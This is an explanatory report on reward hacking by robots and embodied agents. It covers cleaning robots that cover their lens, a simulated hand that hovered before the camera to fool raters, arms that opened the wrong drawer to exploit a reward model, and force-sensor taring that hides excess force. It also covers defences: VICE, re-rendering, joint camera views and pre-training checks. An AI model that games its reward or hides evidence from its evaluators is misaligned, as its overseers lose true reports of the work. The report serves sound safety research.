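# Training robots and embodied agents to keep their sensors and calibration intact

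## How a robot's sensors produce its reward

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a program scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour so that high scores become more common. Engineers use it to teach robots to walk, grasp and assemble parts, because nobody can write out the right motor commands for these tasks in advance. The same methods train simulated bodies, and researchers call both embodied agents.

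In a video game, the reward can be the score on the screen, but a physical robot's reward has to come from cameras, accelerometers, force sensors and the angle sensors in its joints. The robot can block, jolt, overload or misalign these sensors as it moves. If a damaged sensor produces a higher reward than a working one, training will tend to favour whatever behaviour damaged it, and the reward can rise while the task goes undone.

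The learned rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does is its policy, written π. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, define in the standard way:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps of one attempt (an episode), γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less, and E is the average over the ways an attempt can go. The task enters the formula only through r, so whatever produces r determines what the robot learns.

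### One reading, from the world to the policy

In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) taught HoneyBadger, a 12 kg four-legged robot, to walk with eight minutes of real-world practice. The robot's reward depends mostly on its forward speed, which makes the reward a good example to trace from start to finish.

No sensor on the robot directly measures the true speed of its trunk. An accelerometer measures acceleration, and encoders measure the joint angles. Stored calibration numbers then convert the raw readings into physical quantities, or relate one sensor's frame of reference to another's. Next, a program called a state estimator combines several readings into an estimate of position or speed. On the HoneyBadger, this is a Kalman filter, which combines the accelerations with the speed that the leg movements imply.

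The reward program compares the estimated speed v with a target v̄. The main term is 1 when v is between v̄ and 2v̄. Below the target, it is 1 − |v − v̄|/(2v̄). The program also subtracts smaller penalties for twisting, tilting and high torque. With a target of 0.5 m/s, a robot moving at 0.25 m/s earns 0.75 on the speed term. If the estimator read 0.25 m/s too high, the same walk would earn 1. The real robot has no foot-contact sensors, so its estimator assumes that all four feet are always on the ground, and it systematically reads low instead.

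To update the policy, the last step, the algorithm trains a second network, the Q-function, to predict the return from taking action a on observation o. Training reduces the squared difference between Q(o, a) and r + γQ(o′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next step. The policy then shifts towards actions with high Q-values. Because r is only a number, the update treats it the same whether the legs' movement or a filter error produced it.

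A formula over positions and speeds can't score every task. A program can compute the distance between two objects from their positions, for example, but not whether they are clean. For such tasks, a reward model (a learned network that scores behaviour, usually from camera images) replaces the estimator. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained physical arms this way to assemble motherboards and timing belts. For each task they fitted a classifier to recorded examples, which gives a positive reward when it classifies the task as complete and zero otherwise. *SOLE-R1* (2026), also on physical arms, uses a vision-language model (a network that takes in images and text) as its only source of reward. Gao and colleagues warn that every such source can omit a relevant condition or contain an exploitable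 error.

### Measured reward, intended reward and reward hacking

Write s for the true state of the world and o for the sensor reading. The reading depends on s and also on the condition of the measuring equipment, θ, which covers things like dirt on the lens, the zero point of a force gauge and the stored position of a camera. Then:

- reading: o = O(s; θ)
- measured reward: R(o), the score that training maximises
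- intended reward: R\*(s), the score the designers would give if they could see the true state

Much of the literature calls the measured reward the "proxy" or "observed" reward and the intended one the "true" reward. The symbol θ follows *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), which allows θ to vary within an intended range. A robot that turns its head changes its camera's view, which is acceptable. Problems arise when the robot's actions push θ outside the intended range.

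So a policy can raise its measured reward either by changing s, which is its task, or through θ. Sensor exploitation is behaviour that raises measured reward through measurement error rather than by doing the task. It is called sensor tampering when the robot's own action causes the error.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, give a definition of reward hacking that applies to a single policy update. The step from π to π′ is reward hacking if

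J_measured(π′) > J_measured(π) while J_intended(π′) < J_intended(π).

An update that raises both rewards is ordinary learning. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked more generally whether, for two given reward functions, there is any pair of policies where switching from one to the other raises one reward and lowers the other. If policies may choose their actions at random, such a pair exists unless the two rewards rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Ruling out every such pair is therefore a very demanding standard for a sensor to meet. It is also a conservative one, as they acknowledge, because a pair can exist even if training would never move from one policy to the other.

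### The cleaning robot

A common example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), is a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes and might therefore "simply close its eyes".

Suppose the office has ten pieces of dirt and an attempt lasts 20 steps. At the end of each step, the robot loses 1 point for every piece its camera can see, with no discounting. A robot that removes one piece per step scores −9, then −8, and so on until it reaches 0 at the tenth step, for a total of −45. A robot that idles for two steps and covers its lens at step 3 scores −10 twice and 0 from then on, for a total of −20. All ten pieces stay on the floor for all 20 steps, so the designers would score this attempt at −200.

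| Policy | Measured return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean one piece per step | −45 | −45 |
| Idle, then cover the lens at step 3 | −20 | −200 |
| Clean two pieces, then cover the lens at step 3 | −17 | −161 |
| Cover the lens at step 1 | 0 | −200 |

Going from the first row to the second raises the measured return by 25 and lowers the intended return by 155, which is reward hacking by the definition above. The robot that never looks at the room has the highest measured return.

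The trick works because the scoring program finds no dirt in a black image and awards the top score. The program could instead report that the reading is missing. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) formalizes this case. The learner receives its reward through a monitor whose state its actions can change, and the monitor may return no reward at all, which is different from returning a reward of zero. If a human supervisor leaves the room, for example, the scores stop but the task stays the same. Another fix is to award 1 point for each piece of dirt the camera sees going into the bin, so that a blind robot gets no points. But Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot may then make messes in order to clean them up.

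### Random faults, drift and errors the policy causes

A sensor fault is a reading that departs from its specified relation to the world, whatever the cause. Engineers usually sort faults by origin. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) uses five categories for cameras, lidar and radar: hardware, environmental, calibration, software, and combinations of these. These categories suit diagnosis and safety analysis, but what matters for training is how the error relates to the policy, and none of the five is specifically for faults caused by the machine's own behaviour. A lens scratched by road grit and a lens scratched by the robot scraping it along a wall both count as hardware faults.

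Random faults are the mildest kind of sensor fault, and they do little lasting harm if they affect all policies equally. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home sensors, models a noisy reading as x[k] + ε[k], the true value at time k plus a random term. Suppose a success classifier randomly mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures. A policy that succeeds with probability p then has a measured success rate of 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. The gaps between policies shrink by a fifth, which slows learning, but the better policy still scores higher. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) shows that when random flips follow a learnable pattern, an estimator can correct the reward without bias.

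Drift is slow change that makes a stored calibration or a running estimate wrong. In the same notation it is x[k] + d(k − τ), where τ is the moment the drift begins and d moves steadily in one direction. Averaging does not remove it. Bohlinger and colleagues found that a speed estimate from accelerations alone diverged from the true speed after a few seconds. Pure drift depends only on time, so it affects two policies that run side by side about equally, and short attempts limit the error. In *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* (2021), the physical quadruped's position estimate drifted but stayed accurate enough within each episode to compute the reward. Drift is not always clearly separate from the next kind, since rough handling can make a sensor drift faster.

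When a policy's own actions cause the errors, the error rate depends on what the robot does. In the classifier example, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time and doesn't exploit the classifier has a measured success rate of 74%. A policy that never succeeds, but holds the arm in a pose that fools the classifier nine times in ten, has a measured success rate of 90%. The worse policy therefore ranks higher, and no correction based on the average error rate will fix the ranking, because the two policies have different error rates.

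Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model false reward readings with a corruption function that depends on the state. Their hypothetical house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, and in that state the function returns the maximum reward whatever the true reward is. They also prove that if any corruption is possible, no learner can do well in the worst case, because every true reward function has an opposite that, paired with some corruption, produces exactly the same readings. The robot cannot tell from its readings alone whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes.

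### Why training finds these errors without any intention

Early in training, a cleaning robot moves more or less at random. In one attempt, its arm swings in front of the lens for a few steps, and that attempt scores slightly higher than the attempts around it. The update makes the preceding actions slightly more likely. Later attempts cover the lens sooner and for longer, and they score higher still. The system needs no concept of a sensor and no aim of deceiving anyone, because the algorithm keeps whatever scored well. Amodei and colleagues point out that, from the agent's side, an exploit is a valid strategy like any other.

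Which exploits a learner finds depends partly on chance. Opryshko and colleagues planted an exploit in a simulated arm whose task was to reach a target that moved between episodes. Holding the arm's tip in one small region for 15 consecutive steps gave a bonus of 50. Random motion almost never does this, but the standard learner consistently found the bonus once a target happened to fall inside the region, because the legitimate task then brought the arm there.

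Learning agents also exploit reward errors that nobody introduced deliberately. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), a physical quadruped dived forward because falling onto its head registered as high forward speed. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated hand that hovered between the camera and an object, which human judges mistook for a grasp.

Greater capability does not stop a learner from exploiting errors in its reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards into simulated tasks such as traffic control and glucose monitoring, then trained learners of increasing capability. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as capability increased, and in four of those it fell abruptly. Most of the flaws were badly chosen quantities rather than broken sensors, so the result applies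 to robots only by analogy. The analogy seems fair because a wider search reaches more policies, including ones that exploit errors.

### Which sensors feed the policy and which feed the reward

A sensor can feed the policy, the reward or both, and the incentive to keep it intact differs in each case.

Proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own joints and pose, is often used only by the policy, while the reward is computed from camera images. If the robot damages a joint encoder, it becomes clumsier and its score drops, so training encourages it to keep the encoder intact. Damage to a sensor used only for the reward doesn't affect how well the robot acts, so training discourages the damage if the resulting error lowers the score and encourages it if the error raises the score.

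When one sensor provides both the reward and the information a robot acts on, tampering with it can raise the reward but also deprives the robot of information. Everitt and colleagues argue that sharing a sensor therefore reduces the incentive to tamper, since the agent may need the information, and that separate sensors make the net incentive stronger. Suppose the cleaning robot gets 50 extra points for finding its charging dock after the last step, which a switch in the dock registers, and can't remove the lens cover once it is on. With a single camera, cleaning scores −45 + 50 = 5, while covering the lens at step 1 scores 0 because the blind robot misses the dock, so cleaning wins. If a second camera is added only to count dirt, covering that camera scores 0 + 50 = 50, while cleaning still scores 5.

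But sharing a sensor between the policy and the reward is weak protection by itself. In the version without the dock, the robot could use the same camera to find dirt and to earn its reward, and it would still gain by covering the lens, because after that it doesn't need to see to score well. The HoneyBadger uses one speed estimate in both its policy and its reward. If an error in that estimate made it stumble, it would lose points for tilting, but it would lose none if the estimate was too high and it could still walk well enough.

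Some sensors don't affect the reward. The arms in *SOLE-R1* carry a force-torque sensor that the experiments don't use, so a policy could overload it on every attempt without changing the score.

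## Cameras: blocked views and rewards judged from images

A camera image shows the direction to a point but not its distance. In the simplest model of a lens, a point at (X, Y, Z), where Z is its distance in front of the camera, appears in the image at (fX/Z, fY/Z), with f a constant of the lens. Doubling X, Y and Z leaves the image position unchanged, so every point along a line of sight falls on the same pixel, and the camera records only the nearest one. A robot can therefore hide an object behind its own arm (occlusion) or line its hand up with an object it isn't touching, and either can raise its score when the reward is computed from the image.

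### The hand that seemed to grasp

The best-known case is the hand mentioned earlier, which hovered in front of an object instead of grasping it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the method that produced this behaviour, which is for teaching tasks that are hard to write down as a formula. The policy starts by acting at random. From time to time, a person watches two video clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. A program fits a reward model to these choices, reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise the reward model's score, and the program shows the person the pairs of clips it is least certain about. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took the person less than an hour.

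In the grasping task, the person watched from a single camera angle. The policy learned to put the hand between the camera and the ball, where it looked like a grasp, and people approved. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of such cases, reports that the hand never touched the ball. If the ball was a metre from the camera, a hand 70 cm away on the same line of sight would cover it, and the main sign of the gap would be that the hand looked about 1.4 times as large as it should. Choosing this clip over one of the hand waving off to one side was reasonable given the picture, because the hovering hand does look closer to a grasp. A reward model fitted to such choices gives high scores to images of a hand over a ball, and the policy can earn those scores in every later episode, whether or not anyone is watching.

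The learner found this exploit by itself and, according to *AI Deception*, without any explicit awareness of the human evaluator. The exploit counts as sensor tampering in the sense used here because the hand's own position caused the error. OpenAI tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games, so no physical hand was involved. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviours in machine learning, traces the problem to the single viewpoint, which meant the policy never had to learn the fine motor skills needed to handle an object.

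OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. They could then see the gap between the hand and the ball, and no longer mistook hovering for a grasp. This made their judgments more accurate without changing the training method. But it addressed only this one error, and the lines can't show what is behind the hand.

Other experimenters deliberately make it possible for an agent to block the camera. In the simulated grid of *MONA* (2025), an agent can collect its reward more than once by pushing a block in front of a camera.

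### A planner that ignored its own arm

An arm can also spoil an image-based score just by being in the picture. In *KNOW THYSELF*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied arms that push or place objects to match a goal image. At each step, a planner predicts the video that each of many candidate action sequences would produce, keeps the sequences whose outcomes look most like the goal image, and tries variations on them. The arm then carries out the first action of the best sequence before the planner runs again.

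The planner usually chooses actions to minimize the pixel-by-pixel difference between the predicted image and the goal image. If the goal image shows the objects without the arm, every visible part of the arm counts as an error. The planner can then reduce the difference by pulling the arm out of the picture and leaving the object where it is, and it tended to do so. Nobody had introduced this flaw on purpose. In simulation, even with perfect predictions of what each action would do, only 16 of 100 pushes brought the object within 1 cm of its goal. On a physical Franka arm, planners that minimized pixel difference completed none of 30 pushes when their prediction model had learned from videos of one other robot, and 11 of 30 when it had learned from several robots.

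Hu and colleagues' repair uses proprioception. From the joint angles, the shape of the arm and the camera's calibration, a program can work out which pixels the robot covers and leave them out:

cost = λ × (robot's distance from its goal pose) + (image difference outside the robot's pixels)

Here λ sets how much the robot's own pose matters, and it can be zero. With this cost, the success rate in simulation rose from 16% to 95%. With a prediction model that also treated the robot's pixels separately, the physical Franka completed 22 of 30 pushes when the model was trained on videos from one robot and 27 of 30 when it was trained on videos from several.

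But ignoring the robot's pixels can reward hiding objects behind the robot. If a block covers 100 pixels and is out of place, about 200 pixels differ from the goal image, 100 where the block is and 100 where it should be. Covering the block with the gripper reduces the mismatch to 100, while moving the block to its goal reduces it to 0. Hiding the block is therefore a local minimum, meaning it scores better than any small variation on it, even though moving the block to its goal would score better still. Hu and colleagues raised this possibility but reported that it wasn't a problem in practice, because their search was strong enough to find the true solution. A weaker search might settle for hiding the block. A gripper big enough to cover both places at once would reduce the mismatch to 0 without moving the block.

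They also tried a second camera. On a simulated Fetch arm that had to pick up a block and place it on a platform, success rose from 8 of 20 attempts with one view to 14 of 20 with two, and from 4 to 8 with a weaker prediction model. These gains are encouraging, but 20 attempts is a small sample, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of occlusion, because a second view also helps with judging depth.

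### Classifiers that score unfamiliar images as success

In the motherboard and timing-belt experiments described earlier, the reward came from a success classifier, a network that outputs the probability p that an image shows the finished task. The reward is often log p, which rises smoothly as the image looks more like the finished task.

A classifier is only reliable on images like those it learned from. Someone who wants a mug on a coaster might train one on pictures of the mug on the coaster and pictures of it elsewhere on the table. Neither set includes an image where the gripper fills the frame, or an all-black image, so the classifier's output on those could be anything. Reinforcement learning tends to find the unfamiliar images that happen to score high. Singh, Yang and colleagues argue in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) that, with a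 fixed classifier, only failure examples covering the whole state space can prevent this, but nobody has such a set for a real workspace.

One repair, called VICE (variational inverse control with events), collects the failure examples from the policy itself. It adds every state that the policy visits to the classifier's training set, labelled as a failure, and retrains the classifier as learning goes on. The arithmetic explains why this works. Suppose each training batch holds equal numbers of the user's success images and of images from the policy's own attempts. If an image s has frequency e(s) among the success examples and v(s) among the attempts, the best possible classifier outputs

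p(s) = e(s) / (e(s) + v(s))

An image that fools the classifier but looks nothing like the user's examples has e(s) = 0, so its score drops towards zero once the policy starts producing it. The policy may then find another exploit, but each one works only until the classifier learns to reject it. Genuine successes also enter the training set labelled as failures. They keep a decent score only because the user's examples are labelled as successes, and an image equally common in both sets gets p = 0.5. This balance is fragile when there are few examples. Singh and colleagues say image tasks usually need around 50,000 examples.

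Their own addition was to have a person check some of the classifier's results. At fixed intervals, the program picks the state with the highest success probability since the last check, and the person says whether it really is a success. Picking the state with the least certain classification is more common, but it worked less well. An exploit is by definition a failure that the classifier scores as a success, so it turns up among the states with the highest success probabilities.

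Singh and colleagues tested the combinations on a physical Sawyer arm, with 80 success images per task and between 25 and 75 questions. Each figure is the success rate over ten trials:

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | Questions only | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

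Exploitation may not explain the whole first column. In the simulated door-opening and picking tasks, learners with a correct but all-or-nothing reward also failed on most runs, so the fixed classifier may have failed partly because it gave too little guidance. Still, training from the same number of success images worked on all three tasks once the classifier could learn from the policy's own behaviour and from a few dozen answers.

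VICE has since become a standard option. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) include it in *SERL*, a software package for training physical arms, alongside ordinary classifiers and hand-written rewards. They give the same reason for using it, that a policy that maximises log p can discover "adversarial" states that fool the classifier. As the grasping case showed, people who are asked for labels can't label what the image hides if they answer from the robot's own camera image.

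### Opening the wrong drawer in plain view

Fitting a classifier for every task is slow, so roboticists increasingly use general-purpose reward models, which take a written instruction and some video frames and return a score. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026; not the group that ran the motherboard experiments) tested two of these models, Robometer and RoboReward-8B. They found that acting on the wrong object in full view of the camera exploited the models, and that the usual safeguards miss this.

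In the drawer task, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it was already partly open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm pulled that upper drawer more than 20 mm further. Robometer scored eight frames from a camera that the policy did not use, and the reward was its estimated probability of success at the last frame. Control runs instead used the simulator's own record of how far the middle drawer had opened. Every run started from a policy trained on demonstrations and lasted 5,040 attempts.

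Luo and colleagues then ran policies from the simulated training on a physical Franka Research 3 arm, in front of a cabinet built to the same dimensions, with no further training. Success there meant opening the drawer by 6 cm. The physical figures come from 120 trials each:

| Reward in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, physical | Wrong drawer, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
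| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not run | not run |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Re-rendered Robometer | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

(The last row is a repair, explained below.)

Training with either reward model made the policy better at the task but also made it open the wrong drawer far more often. Training with true completion as the reward improved task performance without that increase. On the physical Franka arm, the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer 14 percentage points more often than the true-completion policies (95% interval about 4 to 25), and each of the three Robometer policies did so more often than any of the three true-completion policies. Absolute success rates were low throughout. All the learning happened in simulation, so the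 Franka trials are evidence that the behavior transfers to hardware, not that it arises when training on a physical arm.

The experimenters chose a scene with a second drawer that the policy could open by mistake, but they did not alter the reward models. The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer occasionally, and training made this more common because it scored highly. In this report's terms, this is sensor exploitation without sensor tampering, because the frames were accurate but the reward model scored them wrongly.

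Robometer's published training recipe still has this problem. It rewards the robot for estimated progress and ends the episode once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. On one set of drawer attempts, the estimate passed this threshold in 73% of successes and 89% of wrong-drawer failures. Policies trained with the recipe had a wrong-drawer failure rate about 9 percentage points higher than those trained on true completion.

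### Why the usual checks passed

Before training, people usually check that a reward model can separate successes from failures. A standard measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for perfect separation. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850, which looks fine.

That figure averages over two kinds of failure. Of the 512 attempts, 72 were wrong-drawer failures and 352 were other failures, mostly attempts that achieved very little. Robometer separated successes from the other failures well (0.914) and barely separated them from wrong-drawer failures (0.539). The weighted average is

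(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer attempt above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. A second starting policy had already been trained against learned rewards. Across attempts from that policy and its descendants, Robometer ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes more often than not, yet its overall AUROC was still 0.813.

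The other usual check is whether the success rate rises during training, and it did.

To find out what Robometer's scores depended on, Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", scores fell to almost zero. With "open the top drawer", videos of the middle drawer opening still scored higher than those of the top drawer. The scores therefore depended on whether the instruction was to open a drawer, but little on which drawer it named. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake. Luo and colleagues suggest training such models on more examples of the right action applied to the wrong object.

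### A rule for which outcomes grow, applied to a blocked camera

A short formula accounts for the drawer results, and it applies just as well to occlusion. Training methods often hold a policy near its starting point by maximising the expected reward minus β times a penalty for drifting away from it (the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ). The best policy for that objective reweights what the starting policy already did:

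new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

The new shares are scaled to add up to 1. The formula is exact if all attempts with the same outcome get the same score; otherwise, exp(score/β) must be averaged over those attempts. A small β means strong optimisation. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average over all attempts. On the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 over all attempts. Both outcomes scored well above the overall average, so both became more common, while attempts that achieved little became less common.

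Now take an arm that sometimes blocks the reward camera. The numbers here are invented. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed and score 0.9, another 10% fail while the arm hides the object in a way that looks promising and score 0.7, and the other 80% fail plainly and score 0.1. With β = 0.5, the weights are

- success: 0.1 × exp(1.8) = 0.605
- failure that blocks the view: 0.1 × exp(1.4) = 0.406
- other failures: 0.8 × exp(0.2) = 0.977

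Dividing each by their sum, 1.988, gives the middle column below. The last column repeats the calculation with stronger optimisation.

| Outcome | Before training | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success (scores 0.9) | 10% | 30% | 88% |
| Failure that blocks the view (scores 0.7) | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| Other failures (score 0.1) | 80% | 49% | 0.2% |

At β = 0.5, the success rate triples, but the arm also blocks the camera twice as often. The reward model in this example scores every success above every failure, so its AUROC is 1. Blocking the camera still becomes more common because it only has to score above the average attempt.

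If blocking the view scores slightly more than success, say 0.95, the result gets worse as optimisation gets stronger. At β = 0.5, the shares are 27% success and 30% blocking. With stronger optimisation, at β = 0.02, they are 8% and 92%, and success has fallen below its starting rate, which does give a warning. Luo and colleagues also saw this pattern in simulation, when training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steer the policy. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

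The rule can only reweight behaviour that the starting policy already shows, so an arm that never blocks the camera would keep a share of zero, whereas real training can also produce new behaviour. Using the rule also requires choosing the right behaviours to compare. In a second simulated task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so a wrong stack replaced a correct one, and the relevant comparison was between the scores of wrong and correct stacks. Luo and colleagues made predictions for three arrangements of the cubes before training. In the arrangement where Robometer scored wrong stacks higher (0.67 against 0.55), wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two, they fell from 18% to zero. These results are strong for such a simple rule, but they come from two tasks.

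The evidence includes no physical robot that learned to block its reward camera. In the physical cases above, classifiers failed to teach a Sawyer arm, a planner scored badly on a Franka, and a Franka opened the wrong drawer. The hovering hand and the blocked camera in the grid were simulated. The formula gives a reason to expect occlusion on hardware wherever a starting policy sometimes blocks the view and the reward model scores those attempts above average, but that remains a prediction.

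### Testing a reward before training, and re-rendering it

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so it can also serve as a quick check before training. A developer runs the starting policy, labels each attempt by outcome, scores all the attempts with the proposed reward, and checks whether any bad outcome scores above the attempts it would replace. This took between 120 and 512 attempts in *CRITICHACK*, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check predicted the result correctly in all nine sets of runs, and seven of the nine predictions were made before training. It also works on real video. On the Franka's recordings of the starting policy, Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all trials. Without a simulator, a person has to label the outcomes, and even with one, someone has to think of the bad outcome beforehand. For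 occlusion, that means adding a separate label for "failed with the object hidden", which most evaluations would record as a plain failure.

If the check fails, gentler training only slows the problem down. Luo and colleagues changed the reward instead. After each simulated attempt, they copied the simulator's final state, returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and rendered the frames again for Robometer to score. If an attempt opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new frames showed both drawers closed, and the attempt scored low. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, this eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the drawer task, it worked about as well as rewarding true completion (see the table above), and the improvement carried over to the physical arm.

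Rendering the frames again without resetting the objects didn't help, so the benefit came from the reset. Giving zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved didn't work either, because successful attempts also nudge the other drawers a little.

Re-rendering needs a simulator during training, and in this form it would not reduce occlusion, because it resets the objects but leaves the arm in front of them. A simulator could also render the scene without the arm. This would reveal the hidden object, whereas Hu and colleagues' cost only ignores the pixels in front of it. Rendering without the arm would suit tasks that depend on where an object ends up, but for grasping, the image has to include the hand.

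### Extra, moving and calibrated cameras

The obvious defence against a blocked view is another camera, but its effect depends heavily on how the scores are combined. In the invented example, suppose a second camera has a clear view and gives the blocking failure 0.1, while the first still gives it 0.7. If the reward is the average, the blocking failure scores 0.4. That is still above the overall average of 0.21, and at β = 0.5 its share rises from 10% to 12%. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, its share falls to 7%. But taking the lower score would also give low rewards to real successes that one camera can't see, and the arm often covers the object for good reasons.

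A better option is to give one model both images together. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyviewMeter*, adapted Robometer to do this and measured how well it estimated progress on a scale from 0 to 1. On four simulated tasks, joint prediction cut the error by 41% to 69% compared with averaging separate estimates from the two cameras. The most informative task was stacking one cube on another, because a cube behind another can look like it is on top. On that task, with familiar camera angles, averaging two cameras' estimates did no better than using one camera (average errors of 0.145 and 0.140), while joint prediction had an average error of 0.046. On real tasks, with one fixed camera and one on the wrist, joint prediction had about 21% less error than averaging.

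Tu and colleagues measured these errors on recorded attempts. They did not train a policy to maximise the joint score, so the results give little evidence of how well it would hold up against one. The error figures also leave out failure clips that had no progress labels, and exploits would be found among the failures. The case for joint views as a defence is therefore indirect. It rests on a policy having to produce misleading images in two cameras at once, and on the model inferring more accurately what each camera misses. Neither camera would have helped with the wrong drawer, because it was in plain sight.

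Moving the camera at random between episodes makes it harder for a robot to earn reward by blocking the view, because a hand that lines up with the ball from one position is visibly off to the side from another. In the invented example, suppose a blocking pose scores 0.7 from a fraction q of the camera positions and 0.1 from the rest, so its average score is 0.1 + 0.6q. The pose scores above the overall average, and so keeps becoming more common under weak optimisation, only if q is more than about 0.15. In simulation, robot arms rewarded by a vision-language model for reaching a target have learned to stop along the camera's line of sight to it. Randomising the camera angle during training prevented most of this.

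The defence depends on the policy having no information about the camera's position. If the same camera feeds both the policy and the reward, the policy can in principle learn to line up with it wherever it is. Random camera positions also make the reward model's task harder. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on ordinary images of a simulated pushing task, its error with one camera rose from 0.074 at familiar angles to 0.163 at the most distant ones. The error of the joint model, which always had a fixed second camera, rose only from 0.033 to 0.043.

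Calibration helps with a different part of the problem. Tu and colleagues gave the model the line of sight for each patch of the image, computed from the camera's stored position and lens settings, so it didn't have to infer the viewpoint from appearance. With a single camera on a simulated picking task, this lowered the error by about 21% when the field of view changed. But as they put it, geometry "cannot recover evidence hidden by occlusion", such as an object behind the robot's arm. And if someone has bumped the camera since its last calibration, the computed lines of sight will be wrong.

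## Force and touch sensors: offsets, overload and wear

A camera can show that a gripper is touching a part, but not how hard it is pressing. To measure that force, many arms have a force-torque sensor between the wrist and the gripper, and some hands have touch sensors on the fingers. Engineers use the readings to stop an arm before it breaks something and to penalise rough handling in the reward. If the readings are too low, a rough policy gets a score similar to that of a gentle one.

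### What a wrist sensor reports

A wrist sensor reports three forces and three torques. It responds to everything that loads it, so contact is only one part of the reading:

reading = contact force + gripper's weight + gripper's inertia + offset + noise

The inertia term is the load from speeding up, slowing down or turning the gripper. The offset is the reading the sensor would give with no load, and it drifts with temperature and mechanical stress.

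The unwanted terms in a force reading can be large. Shaker and Erden (2026), in *Real-Time Non-Contact Force Compensation for Wrist-Mounted Force/Torque Sensors*, measured them on a physical arm holding a surgical training instrument. With nothing touching the instrument, the raw readings were off by 2.7 to 5.1 N on average, depending on the axis.

Turning the gripper separates its weight from the offset, because gravity then pulls on the sensor from another direction while the offset stays the same. Suppose a sensor reads 3.4 N along its axis with the gripper hanging down and −2.6 N with the gripper pointing up. Half the sum, 0.4 N, is the offset, and half the difference, 3 N, is the weight. Shaker and Erden's program updates its estimates of the weight and the offset after each reading as the arm moves. The estimates settled after 242 readings, about a quarter of a second, and the average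 force error fell to between 0.06 and 0.13 N. The program leaves out inertia, which is reasonable only for slow movements.

### Setting the zero while the robot is pressing

The simplest way to remove an offset is taring. When nothing should be touching the gripper, a program averages some readings and subtracts the average from all later ones. If something is touching the gripper during taring, the later readings will be wrong.

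Suppose a robot has to keep its contact force below 10 N, and its program zeroes the force sensor while the gripper is pressing on the table with 5 N. The program stores the 5 N as part of the offset. When the gripper later presses on a part with 12 N, the corrected reading is 12 − 5 = 7 N, which is under the limit even though the actual force exceeds it. A residual test in free air could catch the error, because the sensor would read −5 N there.

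Whether training would encourage this depends on when the program tares the sensor. A training algorithm normally credits an action only with rewards that come later in the same attempt. If the program tares between attempts, a policy earns no extra reward by ending one attempt with its gripper on the table, although the error can still occur by accident. If the program tares during an attempt, for example whenever the arm pauses, pressing during the pause lowers every later force penalty in that attempt, so training can reinforce this form of sensor tampering.

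### Estimating the offset continuously

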